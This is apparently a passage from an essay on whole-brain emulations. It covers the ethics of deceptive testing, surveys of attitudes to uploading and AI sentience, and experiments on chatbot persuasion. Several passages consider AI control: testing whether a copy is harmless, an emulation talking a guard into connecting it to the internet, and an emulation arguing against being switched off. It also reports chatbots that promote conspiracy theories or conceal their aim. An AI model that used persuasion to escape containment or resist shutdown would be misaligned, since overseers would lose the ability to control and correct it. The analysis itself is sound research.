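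Consent would not solve the problem for Emma either. She cannot agree to the process that creates her, and nobody can give informed consent to a deception that depends on their ignorance. A copy of a real person is in a better position. The pharmacist could agree before her scan to a set number of staged trials, with limits on pain and a ban on deleting any copy, much as volunteers for medical research agree not to know whether they are getting a drug or a placebo. But the copies would bear all the consequences, and one that woke up in a staged bereavement might feel that the original had no right to agree on its behalf.

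The company could reply that an untested emulation might be a disaster for humanity. Bradley and Saad accept that anyone who creates such minds has strong moral reasons to make them safe, and they do not claim that an ethical method is impossible. They are suspicious of the reply because people have justified many atrocities as necessary to protect their own group. They conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have solved these problems.

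Harsh testing could also give a harmless emulation good reason to fear and resent humans, if it learned what its testers had done to earlier copies. If the testers edited out the resentment, the emulation's friendliness would be partly their own work, and so weaker evidence of its character. Salamon concedes that moral objections might rule out the kind of controlled system she describes. Humans would then have to rely more on the scanned person's record and on checks of hardware, speed and the number of copies, which do not require deceiving or altering a mind.

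## Surveys and vignette studies of attitudes to uploaded and artificial minds

Moral objections to testing an emulation matter only to people who think it has feelings. In 2017 Hanson and Caplan disagreed about how many people would think so, and Hanson offered to bet $10,000 on the answer.

### The bet over whether emulations feel

The argument began with a ten-year-old study in which the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a woman, a foetus, a dead body, a robot and God. Most of the variation in the answers was explained by a factor they called Experience, the capacity for things like pain, pleasure and desire. The robot scored almost zero on Experience, lower than the dead body.

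Hanson thought the robot scored badly only because people saw no sign of such capacities in it. He argued that emulations would be more articulate and expressive than most humans and could quickly convince people that they had these capacities. Viewers already respond this way to the robots in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. He offered even odds that respondents in a repeat survey with characters like these would see them as creatures that people should avoid hurting.

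Caplan turned him down on Econlib, an economics website. He puts little faith in any single paper on a strange subject, and he saw little connection between the bet and how humans would treat emulations. Even if people told a pollster that emulations were as human as anyone, he expected them to act otherwise, since most people who advocate vegetarianism don't practise it.

In a second Econlib post (2017), Caplan wrote that every living character made of biochemicals scored at least half the maximum for Experience, and that only God scored as low as the robot. He offered to bet up to $500 that an emulation would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. He also proposed separate bets that no country of more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs.

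These bets conflict less than the two men's views do. A foetus, or a person in a permanent vegetative state, scored roughly 0.5. If an emulation scored 0.55, Caplan would win his $500, but many respondents might also think it wrong to hurt the emulation, and then Hanson would win his $10,000. The legal bets are about a higher level of acceptance, the freedom to work, which people can deny to a being even if they believe it feels pain, as they do with horses.

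Caplan used television drama to argue that people would feel less sympathy for emulations than for other mammals. An Econlib reader objected that fiction is extremely weak evidence, and described a short story in which a character feels terrible guilt after hurting a robot that shrieks. Experiments with invented stories are somewhat better evidence, because researchers can measure how the audience reacts.

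### Who approves of mind uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people a story about a scientist who uploads himself. Tiny machines enter his brain, replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that he had behaved irresponsibly or that his act should be illegal. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

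The first group were Americans recruited online, the next two were visitors to a public library near Helsinki, and the last were Finnish students. The table shows how much approval changed with each extra point on three other seven-point scales, after controlling for the other traits the researchers kept in each analysis.

| Sample | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction | Variation in approval explained |
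|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans | −0.25 | Not included | +0.10 | 20 per cent |
| 160 library visitors | −0.27 | Not included | +0.24 | 31 per cent |
| 221 library visitors | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32 per cent |
| 303 students | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9 per cent |

Purity means concern with decency and with acts that seem degrading. Sexual disgust is how strongly somebody recoils from, for example, overhearing two strangers having sex. Sensitivity to germs made no difference. A student who scored two points higher than another on purity and sexual disgust, and two points lower on science fiction, would approve of the upload by about one point less. That gap is noticeable, but the three traits together explained only about a tenth of the variation among students.

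Few participants were revolted. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked directly how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, the average ratings were below 3 out of 7. But evidence that the copy is kind would not answer an objection based on purity. One such objector, Leon Kass, had political influence as chair of the US President's Council on Bioethics, and he openly appealed to his own disgust when he condemned technologies of this kind.

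Science fiction was linked to approval of uploading in every sample, but reading it may not cause the approval. People who already like the idea may choose to read about it.

The evidence on fear of death is thinner because the researchers measured it in only one of the four studies. Each additional point of death anxiety was associated with about 0.15 points more approval of uploading, but the link was no longer statistically significant once they added disgust to the analysis. They also report that people who condemn suicide are more favourable to uploading. But they say that higher scores on their scale indicate greater acceptance of suicide, and if that is right, the result means that people who accept suicide are more favourable.

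Among the Americans, approval fell by 0.11 for each point of religiosity. In the first Finnish study, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for purity and respect for authority. In a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues used nearly the same story and asked 1,007 people what they thought happened after death. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, average approval was 4.58 among those who expected nothing, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife.

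About a third of these participants were atheists and only a quarter were monotheists, so a more religious country would presumably score lower, though perhaps only slightly. If 70 per cent of people believed in an afterlife and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the average would fall from about 4.2 to 4.1.

People who felt that their lives mattered in the universe also approved less of uploading, whatever they believed about death, though this accounted for under 4 per cent of the variation in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that uploading may look to some people like cheating God or breaking the natural order, but say they cannot yet explain the pattern.

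The same 1,007 people had answered questions about moral dilemmas and their own personalities. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) reports that those who approved of mind upload tended to be more willing to sacrifice one person for the benefit of many, and to score higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain. They were approving of somebody else's upload and may not want their own. But if they were also the first to volunteer, the candidates for scanning would be less trustworthy than the average human, and whoever tested them would have a larger number of dangerous people to identify.

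### Approving of the procedure and trusting the copy

These scores all measure how participants judged the scientist's decision, not whether they would trust the man in the computer, let him make more copies of himself or give him a vote. A participant who thinks the scientist killed himself might condemn him but still pity the copy, and one who approves of the invention might want the copy kept on a machine with no outside connection. Because the scientist wakes up in the story, participants also did not have to decide whether an emulation can be conscious, which Caplan and Hanson disagree about.

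One of the library experiments had four versions, in which the scientist woke up in a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between them. The researchers concluded that people condemn the transfer itself, whatever the destination, which would favor emulations without bodies. But only about 40 people read each version. If their answers varied as much as those in the 2023 study, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more, so it could easily have missed one as large as the gap between people who believed in an afterlife and people who did not.

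*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) asked 128 people to imagine being uploaded. They spent an average of 71 minutes on a website about two uploaded men, whose stories came from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload their minds if their bodies were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a 2020 survey. Thornton and colleagues interpret this as growing support, but the study had no control group, and samples this small can differ by 11 points by chance.

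Participants also ranked the things that worried them most about uploading.

| Worry | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| Hacking or loss of privacy | 66 |
| Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Who would own my mind | 64 |
| Only the rich and powerful would have access | 49 |
| Corrupt or evil minds would survive | 38 |

The last of these comes closest to a fear of what emulations might do to other people, and it received about 5 per cent of the points. The website had encouraged participants to identify with the uploaded men, so they worried mainly about becoming victims, and the low score does not show that the public thinks emulations are harmless. A voter who expects to stay biological, and who has read about emulations being copied a million times and run at high speed, would probably rank the dangers differently.

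The most popular benefit by far was being there for loved ones after death. That fits Hanson's hope that personal ties would protect emulations, at least those with living relatives. The relatives would still have to accept the copy as the person they knew. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who preserve the dead for future revival. They thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first for people preserved today, but even these practitioners were divided on whether it would really bring anyone back.

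This doubt doesn't affect whether the copy is harmless, since an exact copy of the pharmacist would behave as she did whether or not it was really her. But someone who saw it as a stranger with her memories might not count her 40 years of good conduct in its favor.

### Respect, rights and bans

Surveys about artificial minds, which mainly ask about AI, have had larger and more representative samples than the uploading studies. Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey since 2021. One round in 2021 and two in 2023 drew 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs (those with feelings) deserve to be treated with respect, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. But 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans.

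If these figures describe the same public, at least 40 per cent of Americans want people to respect sentient AI and also want to stop anyone from making it. These views are consistent, because a person can oppose creating a being and still want others to treat it decently once it exists. If the same is true of emulations, the strongest demand for restriction might come before the first scan.

The same survey offers a little evidence on the bet. One in five respondents thought some AIs were already sentient, and one in ten thought ChatGPT was. So a substantial minority will attribute feelings to something not made of biochemicals, after far less persuasion than an articulate emulation could attempt. The 71 per cent figure is weaker evidence for Hanson, because respondents were told that the AI is sentient, and Caplan's point is that people would not believe this.

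Moral concern for AI and the sense that AI is a threat both rose between 2021 and 2023. Sentience Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few data points, but the two feelings evidently can grow together. A campaign that made people care more about emulations might therefore leave them just as frightened.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the newest wave, a nationally representative sample from 2024, with a sample from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. The Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex, but its answers differed substantially from those of the representative sample. This is a problem for the uploading studies, because the 1,007 people in the 2023 study and most of Thornton's participants came from Prolific. The comparison did not cover uploading, so the size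 and direction of any error are unknown, but an average approval of 4.2 is so close to neutral that a small error could put the true average on the other side.

Survey respondents asked about "sentient AI" probably picture a programmed machine, not a copy of a human mind. Their support for banning sentient AI may therefore overstate support for banning emulated minds. But legislators could write a ban on sentient AI broadly enough to cover emulated minds too, and a public that wanted the ban might not notice or mind.

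### What experts expect the public to believe

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, whether and when digital minds would be created and how people would receive them. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 50 per cent chance that one would exist by 2050 and a 65 per cent chance by 2100.

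They expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, but they also expected society to split over the question. They thought moderate support might emerge for basic protection from harm, while support for full civil rights would stay limited. This resembles the survey results, in which far more people endorsed respect than rights. It is also compatible with both original bets, since Hanson's concerned harm and Caplan's concerned the right to quit.

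The forecasters were told to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI made by machine learning no later than 2040. An emulation might more easily convince people that it has experiences. The forecasters judged brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, and an emulation that remembers a human childhood could point to that past when asked why it should feel anything. The public might not share the forecasters' view of brain simulations.

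The public might also have heard many other machines claim to have feelings before emulations arrive. The experts thought that most AI systems without experience would not make this claim, but noted that even a small share of a huge population would be a large number. If one in 100 of 50 million unfeeling systems claimed to suffer, there would be 500,000 false claims. People who had learned to ignore these claims might ignore the pharmacist too, unless she could prove that she came from a scan.

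Sentience Institute compared its 2021 results with predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found that forecasters had underestimated support for legal rights and for a ban on sentient AI, as well as how much people saw AI as a threat to future people. They had overestimated how many people believed that artificial sentience was possible. If Caviola and Saad's experts made similar errors, emulations would meet both more sympathy and more hostility than the experts predict. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

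### Humanlike friends and humanlike rivals

Emulations would be more humanlike than any machine in these surveys, and experiments suggest that this could help or hurt them. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm various invented AIs. The AIs differed in 11 features at once, which let the researchers separate the effect of each. All 11 raised moral concern. The largest effects came from a humanlike body and from social qualities such as showing emotion, recognising it in others, cooperating and making moral judgements.

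An emulation of a decent person would have all the social qualities from the start, including a conscience. It would lack a body unless somebody built or rented one for it, but that is easier than creating a conscience.

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability*, by Kumar Yogeeswaran, Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2016), participants watched a video of either an android, which looks almost exactly like a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. Participants who were told that the robot could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks found the android more threatening than the humanoid, and supported robotics research less after seeing the android. Those who weren't told this found the two robots about equally threatening.

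Human likeness therefore seems to frighten people mainly when it comes with superior ability. If so, an emulation that runs at human speed and costs far more than the worker it copies would benefit from looking human. One that runs 1,000 times faster and takes people's jobs might be better off with a plainly artificial face, although it would then lose some of the moral concern that a humanlike body brings.

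In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed some people robots that could supposedly disregard human commands, and showed others robots that could not. The first group felt a greater threat to jobs, safety and human distinctiveness, and was more opposed to robotics research. An emulation with the right to quit its job would also be able to refuse commands, so granting that right might alarm humans even if it calmed the emulations. Caplan's docile slaves would presumably alarm people least, as long as people believed they were docile.

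None of these robots had ever been a person, which could greatly affect how people respond. People may feel that a robot that writes poetry takes something away from humanity, but they could see an emulated poet as a continuation of it. Or they might resent the emulation more than the robot, as a counterfeit person. The robot experiments cannot settle this, because they measure how threatened people feel by an outsider and do not tell participants that the outsider was once human.

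Moral concern for an AI also doesn't imply trust in it, just as most people think it wrong to torture a prisoner but still want the prisoner locked up. Ladak's participants judged whether it would be wrong to harm an AI, so their answers don't show whether they expected the AI to harm them.

### Answers that cost nothing

Caplan's point about vegetarians applies to almost all of this evidence, because respondents give up nothing when they say that an imaginary being deserves respect. The neighbour with $10,000 in savings from the earlier example might change his answer when he learned that he would lose most of his income once copies could do his job. Surveys could also understate sympathy for emulations. A reader of Caplan's post predicted that many people would call emulations mere programs in a survey, then treat one as a person after a short conversation with it. Attitudes have often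 shifted once a new technology came into use.

Hypothetical questions are better for comparing cases than for predicting how people would vote, but these studies omit the comparisons that matter most for emulations. The uploading stories involve a single, unedited copy running at an unspecified speed. A respondent could approve of the upload based on the first claim of harmlessness, that he has no present wish to harm anyone, without considering the other two claims.

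A vignette study could fill part of this gap. Researchers could describe the pharmacist as one emulation or a thousand, edited or unedited, and running at human speed or 1,000 times faster, which makes eight versions of the story. They could ask participants separately whether she is safe to have around and whether she should be allowed to run, to work for pay and to vote. If answers varied as much as they did in the 2023 study, about 130 people per version would be enough to detect a half-point difference between any two versions, or roughly 1,050 people in total, slightly more than took part in that study.

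To meet Caplan's objection, the researchers would have to make generosity cost participants money. They could pay each participant ten dollars and ask how much of it they would give up to keep a pleading chatbot from being deleted. This would test attitudes to a chatbot rather than an emulation, but participants would at least lose real money.

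## Persuasion and contact experiments

Opinions may also be easy to change when stating them has no consequences. In one online experiment, 400 Americans read about digital humans, simulations of whole people that worked exactly like the originals and could suffer just as much. They rated how bad it would be to harm one, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary person. About half of them then exchanged four rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4o, which argued for a rating of 100, and their average rating rose from 44 to 57. The rest discussed chimpanzees with it, and their average rating for harming a chimpanzee rose from 84 to 88, though it had less room to rise.

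The experiment also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Caplan. Participants had been told in the description that digital humans could suffer like anyone else, yet before the conversation they rated this capacity at an average of only 54 out of 100. The average rose to 64 afterward. Caplan had offered to bet that an emulation would score below 0.6 for Experience. By this measure, which is narrower than the one he proposed, he would have won before the conversation and lost after it.

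Participants probably changed some of their answers out of politeness. A chatbot had just urged them to change their answers when the researchers showed them their first ones and invited them to revise any they no longer agreed with. The researchers suspect that politeness explains part of the result, and perhaps much of it.

GPT-4o was also arguing on behalf of imaginary beings, and about their suffering rather than their harmlessness. No published experiment seems to have had an AI argue for its own rights or try to convince people that it was safe. The evidence on how well an emulation could persuade people to accept it therefore comes from chatbots arguing about other subjects, usually politics.

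### What chatbots do to political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most effective standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points out of 100 compared with the control group, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

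The researchers tried eight strategies, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point.

A language model rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, and professionals checked some of its ratings. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent information persuaded people no better than one without that instruction.

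An honest emulation would therefore lose little persuasiveness by keeping to the truth, provided it had enough true things to say, while a liar might lose a lot. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories as effectively as it could refute them, but that instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. A rule that hinders liars more than honest speakers could work as a costly signal, if somebody checked the claims.

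A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

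| Who did the persuading | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | About 12.9 points |

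Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with the various groups of humans. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

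These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. An emulation's supporters would have to keep making their case, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

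### Why speed matters to persuasion

The AI's main advantage in the 2026 study was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

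An emulation would start out closer to the debaters than to the chatbots. The pharmacist would have a pharmacist's knowledge and would compose her sentences at a human pace in subjective time. If she wrote as fast as the debaters, a 294-word reply would take her almost nine subjective minutes. At five times human speed, this would take less than two minutes of calendar time, and at 1,000 times, about half a second. A limit on an emulation's speed would therefore restrain its persuasiveness along with its other powers.

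She could get around the limit by having a language model write for her, at a tiny fraction of her running cost, but anyone who wanted to ban her could use one too. If both sides had equally good models, the outcome might again depend on which side had the better case, or on who owned the models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI could favor one side by choosing which positions their systems will argue for.

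### Labels, motives and a stake in the outcome

Participants in the 2026 comparison did not know who was talking to them. People listening to an emulation usually would, but knowing might make little difference on its own. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The message moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the differences between the labels were small enough to be due to chance.

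Earlier experiments seemed to find that arguments were less persuasive when people attributed them to an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In a set of experiments on moral dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but followed the advice of both equally often.

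That result gives little reason to expect emulations to succeed. A listener can accept a chatbot's case for a housing policy without trusting the chatbot, because the case rests on facts about housing. But when an emulation argues that it is harmless, the dispute is about whether it can be trusted.

Knowing a chatbot's motive affects persuasion more than knowing that it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot working for a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified the chatbot as AI. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group had realised it was AI anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for and told it to conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and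 they argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. All three figures compare answers before and after a conversation, because the study had no control group without one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a different kind of motive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and had ChatGPT argue against it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing political party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. The share of participants who abandoned their belief completely was 22 per cent with the warning and 34 per cent without it. Those who had seen the warning stayed engaged, writing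 more and arguing harder than those who had not.

The AI had nothing to gain in either experiment. An emulation asking not to be switched off would have as much at stake as anyone can, and every listener would know it without being told. If that knowledge halved the emulation's effect, and the rest faded as fast as in the 2026 follow-up, less than one point of change would remain ten months after one conversation. This estimate may be too low for an honest emulation, because participants who resisted in the British study were probably reacting in part to the order to conceal, which an honest emulation would not be following.

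### Stories on the doorstep

The best-known experiments on reducing prejudice through conversation used human volunteers and relied less on facts. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers who talked with South Florida voters at their doors for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. Voters in a comparison group talked about recycling. The conversations about being judged reduced prejudice for at least three months, and canvassers who were not transgender did about as well as those who were.

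In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three more field experiments, in which canvassers talked with nearly 7,000 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Conversations in which both sides told personal stories without passing judgement changed attitudes for at least four months. When canvassers left out the stories and used only arguments, the conversations had no detectable effect.

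However, language models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to copy this method, known as deep canvassing, persuaded people less than models told only to be persuasive. One likely reason is that a language model has no personal experiences to tell stories about. Another is that most of the British statements concerned policies, whereas the canvassers were trying to change feelings about a group of people. Chatbots can still have some effect on such feelings. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o hold personalised conversations about transgender rights that appealed to each participant's own moral values, and reported a significant increase in support.

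An emulation could use both methods. The pharmacist really did have a childhood, and she could describe waking up after the scan to learn that her old employer was debating whether to keep her running. But listeners might already have heard equally moving stories that chatbots had made up, so she would need records of her life and of the scan before her story could have the same effect as a canvasser's.

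### What contact between groups achieves

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that members of hostile groups would like each other more if they met as equals, cooperated on shared goals, and had the support of the authorities. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of this idea with about 250,000 participants. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with a correlation of about −0.21. Contact reduced prejudice even without Allport's conditions, though the effect was stronger when they were met.

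A correlation of that size explains about 4 per cent of the differences between people, and even this may overstate the effect of contact. In many of the studies, researchers compared people who already knew members of the other group with people who did not, and tolerant people are more likely to make such friends.

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) therefore applied a stricter test in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*. They kept only the 27 experiments that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Contact still usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced racial and ethnic prejudice considerably less than other kinds. None of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25, who would cast most of the votes on any law about emulations.

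For *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa organised amateur football leagues for Christians displaced by the Islamic State and randomly assigned some of them to teams with Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But the effect did not clearly extend to Muslims outside football. They were hardly more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their general attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently.

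### Working beside an emulation

An emulation running at human speed could meet most of Allport's conditions. The hospital could put the pharmacist back in the dispensary, on a screen or in a robot body, where she would check prescriptions with her former colleagues. They would share a goal and have management's support.

Equal status is harder to arrange. If the hospital owned her, her colleagues could ask for her to be switched off and she could not resign. They would meet her roughly as a master meets a servant, the kind of contact Allport expected to do the least good. Contact may therefore do little to win emulations the freedom to work and own property until they already have it. A government could get around this problem by granting a few emulations the legal standing of employees for a trial period.

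Relatives would need less persuading, because they would not start as strangers from hostile groups, as the Iraqi players did. But a man's affection for an emulated mother who remembers his first day at school probably would not extend to other emulations, given how little the players' goodwill spread beyond football. He might come to regard her as an exception.

Copying would complicate this, because someone who trusts the pharmacist might readily trust a thousand of her copies, who look like her and remember the same staff parties. Trust would then spread easily within a copy family but hardly at all beyond it. Some of that trust could be misplaced, since editing or selection might have changed some copies since anyone last worked with them.

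A fast emulation could keep up this contact only by slowing down to human speed. If its friends kept running 1,000 times faster, it would miss about six weeks of their lives during a one-hour meeting and eleven months during an eight-hour shift. An emulated mother might accept that on her son's birthday, but it is hard to imagine a whole society of fast emulations doing so every day unless the law required it or humans paid them very well.

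The effect of contact also depends on how many emulations there are. All the AI chips expected by the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If each of them regularly worked or talked with 50 biological humans, 100,000 people would know one personally, or about one person in 80,000. Everyone else would learn about emulations from the news and television drama. Contact could change public opinion directly only if emulations were plentiful and ran slowly. Their owners would have little commercial reason to keep cheap emulations slow.

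### When a good argument lowers trust

An emulation's skill at arguing can also count against her, because the ability to change minds is itself a power. If she can talk nearly half of her opponents into supporting a policy, she might also be able to talk a guard into connecting her to the internet. Her eloquence may help convince people that she wishes nobody harm, but also make them less likely to believe that she is unable to do any.

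The bargaining example shows how these effects could cancel out. Humans needed 50 per cent trust to keep the peace if emulations had a 0.7 chance of winning a later conflict, and 63 per cent if the chance was 0.9. Suppose a brilliant speech raises a listener's trust from 50 to 63 per cent, a rise about as large as the AI's effect on political opinions. Suppose it also convinces her that such a speaker could divide and outmanoeuvre any government, so she raises her estimate of the emulations' chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9. She is then as close to favouring an attack as she was before the speech. The comparison with the AI's effect is only illustrative, because points on an opinion scale are not probabilities.

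*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of fictional disasters, includes a story in which attractive robots, many of them trained to argue for their own sentience, win legal rights and eventually hold public office. A reader who takes the story seriously will see a moving speech by an emulation as an early step toward the same disaster.

But persuasive skill does not always cause distrust. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted false theories more favourably than the one that refuted them, and it increased their trust in AI more. Listeners who do not suspect manipulation may feel that they had an interesting conversation. People who were not part of the conversation are more likely to be distrustful. If an official interviews the pharmacist for a month and then recommends releasing her, the official's superiors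 cannot tell whether the official discovered the truth or was manipulated, and they may become more alarmed as she convinces more officials.

Humans could instead make the case on the emulation's behalf. The Florida canvassers show that speakers need not belong to the group they defend, and biological humans would not be arguing for their own release. Friends who knew the pharmacist before the scan would be the best choice, provided they relied on what they had seen her do then. If they only repeated what she had told them since, a suspicious listener would assume she was using them. Listeners would have the same reason to distrust hired advocates, and the advocates' fee would be another. Human advocates would also have less effect, judging by the canvassers' 6.9 points.

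An emulation could make its case through open records, without a gifted speaker. It could answer questions in writing, with every answer published alongside logs of what it ran on and whom it contacted. Critics would have weeks to check claims that a listener in a fast conversation would let pass. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message, so a transcript that worked like such a message would have about a third less effect than a conversation. This loss is partly a benefit with an audience that fears manipulation, because the remaining effect depends less on the speaker's skill.

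Text alone can also soften opposition to rights. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) asked internet users about 11 possible rights for advanced future AI and robots. They disliked the idea at first, but became more favourable after reading short explanations. Examples of non-human entities that already hold rights, and a statement that rights do not require being human, were among the most effective. These explanations covered what the law allows and did not address whether the robots would be safe.

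A rule that only humans may speak for emulations would deny emulations the equal status that makes contact most effective, and a harmless emulation could reasonably resent being barred from a debate about its own future. Letting emulations speak in public, at human speed and length, would remove the part of their advantage that depends on speed while still allowing them a voice.

### Changing an opinion and calming a fear

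Nearly all the persuasion experiments measured whether people agreed with a statement about policy, which is different from whether they feared for their own safety. Someone might agree that emulations deserve legal protection and still be too afraid to accept treatment in a hospital where an emulation controls the drug supply.

Views that matter more to people also seem to move less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris for about six minutes with people likely to vote for Donald Trump. It moved them 3.9 points towards her, about a third of the largest shift in an experiment on policy questions, though the two experiments differed in other ways. A fear of death or poverty is probably more deeply held than a preference for a candidate.

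Arguments may also remove a belief without removing the feeling that led to it. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes experiments in which a chatbot debated conspiracy theories with over 3,000 people. The chatbot weakened their beliefs, but most still held them, and the psychologist Robbie Sutton, commenting on the experiments, thinks the needs that made the theories attractive were still there. A person who feels powerless about new technology might give up one frightening story about emulations and adopt another.

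*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment about an imaginary AI assistant that used separate questionnaires to measure how people thought it should be treated, how threatened they felt, and whether they thought governments should ban advanced AI. An experiment in which an emulation, or an actor playing one, argued that it was harmless would also need to measure these attitudes separately.

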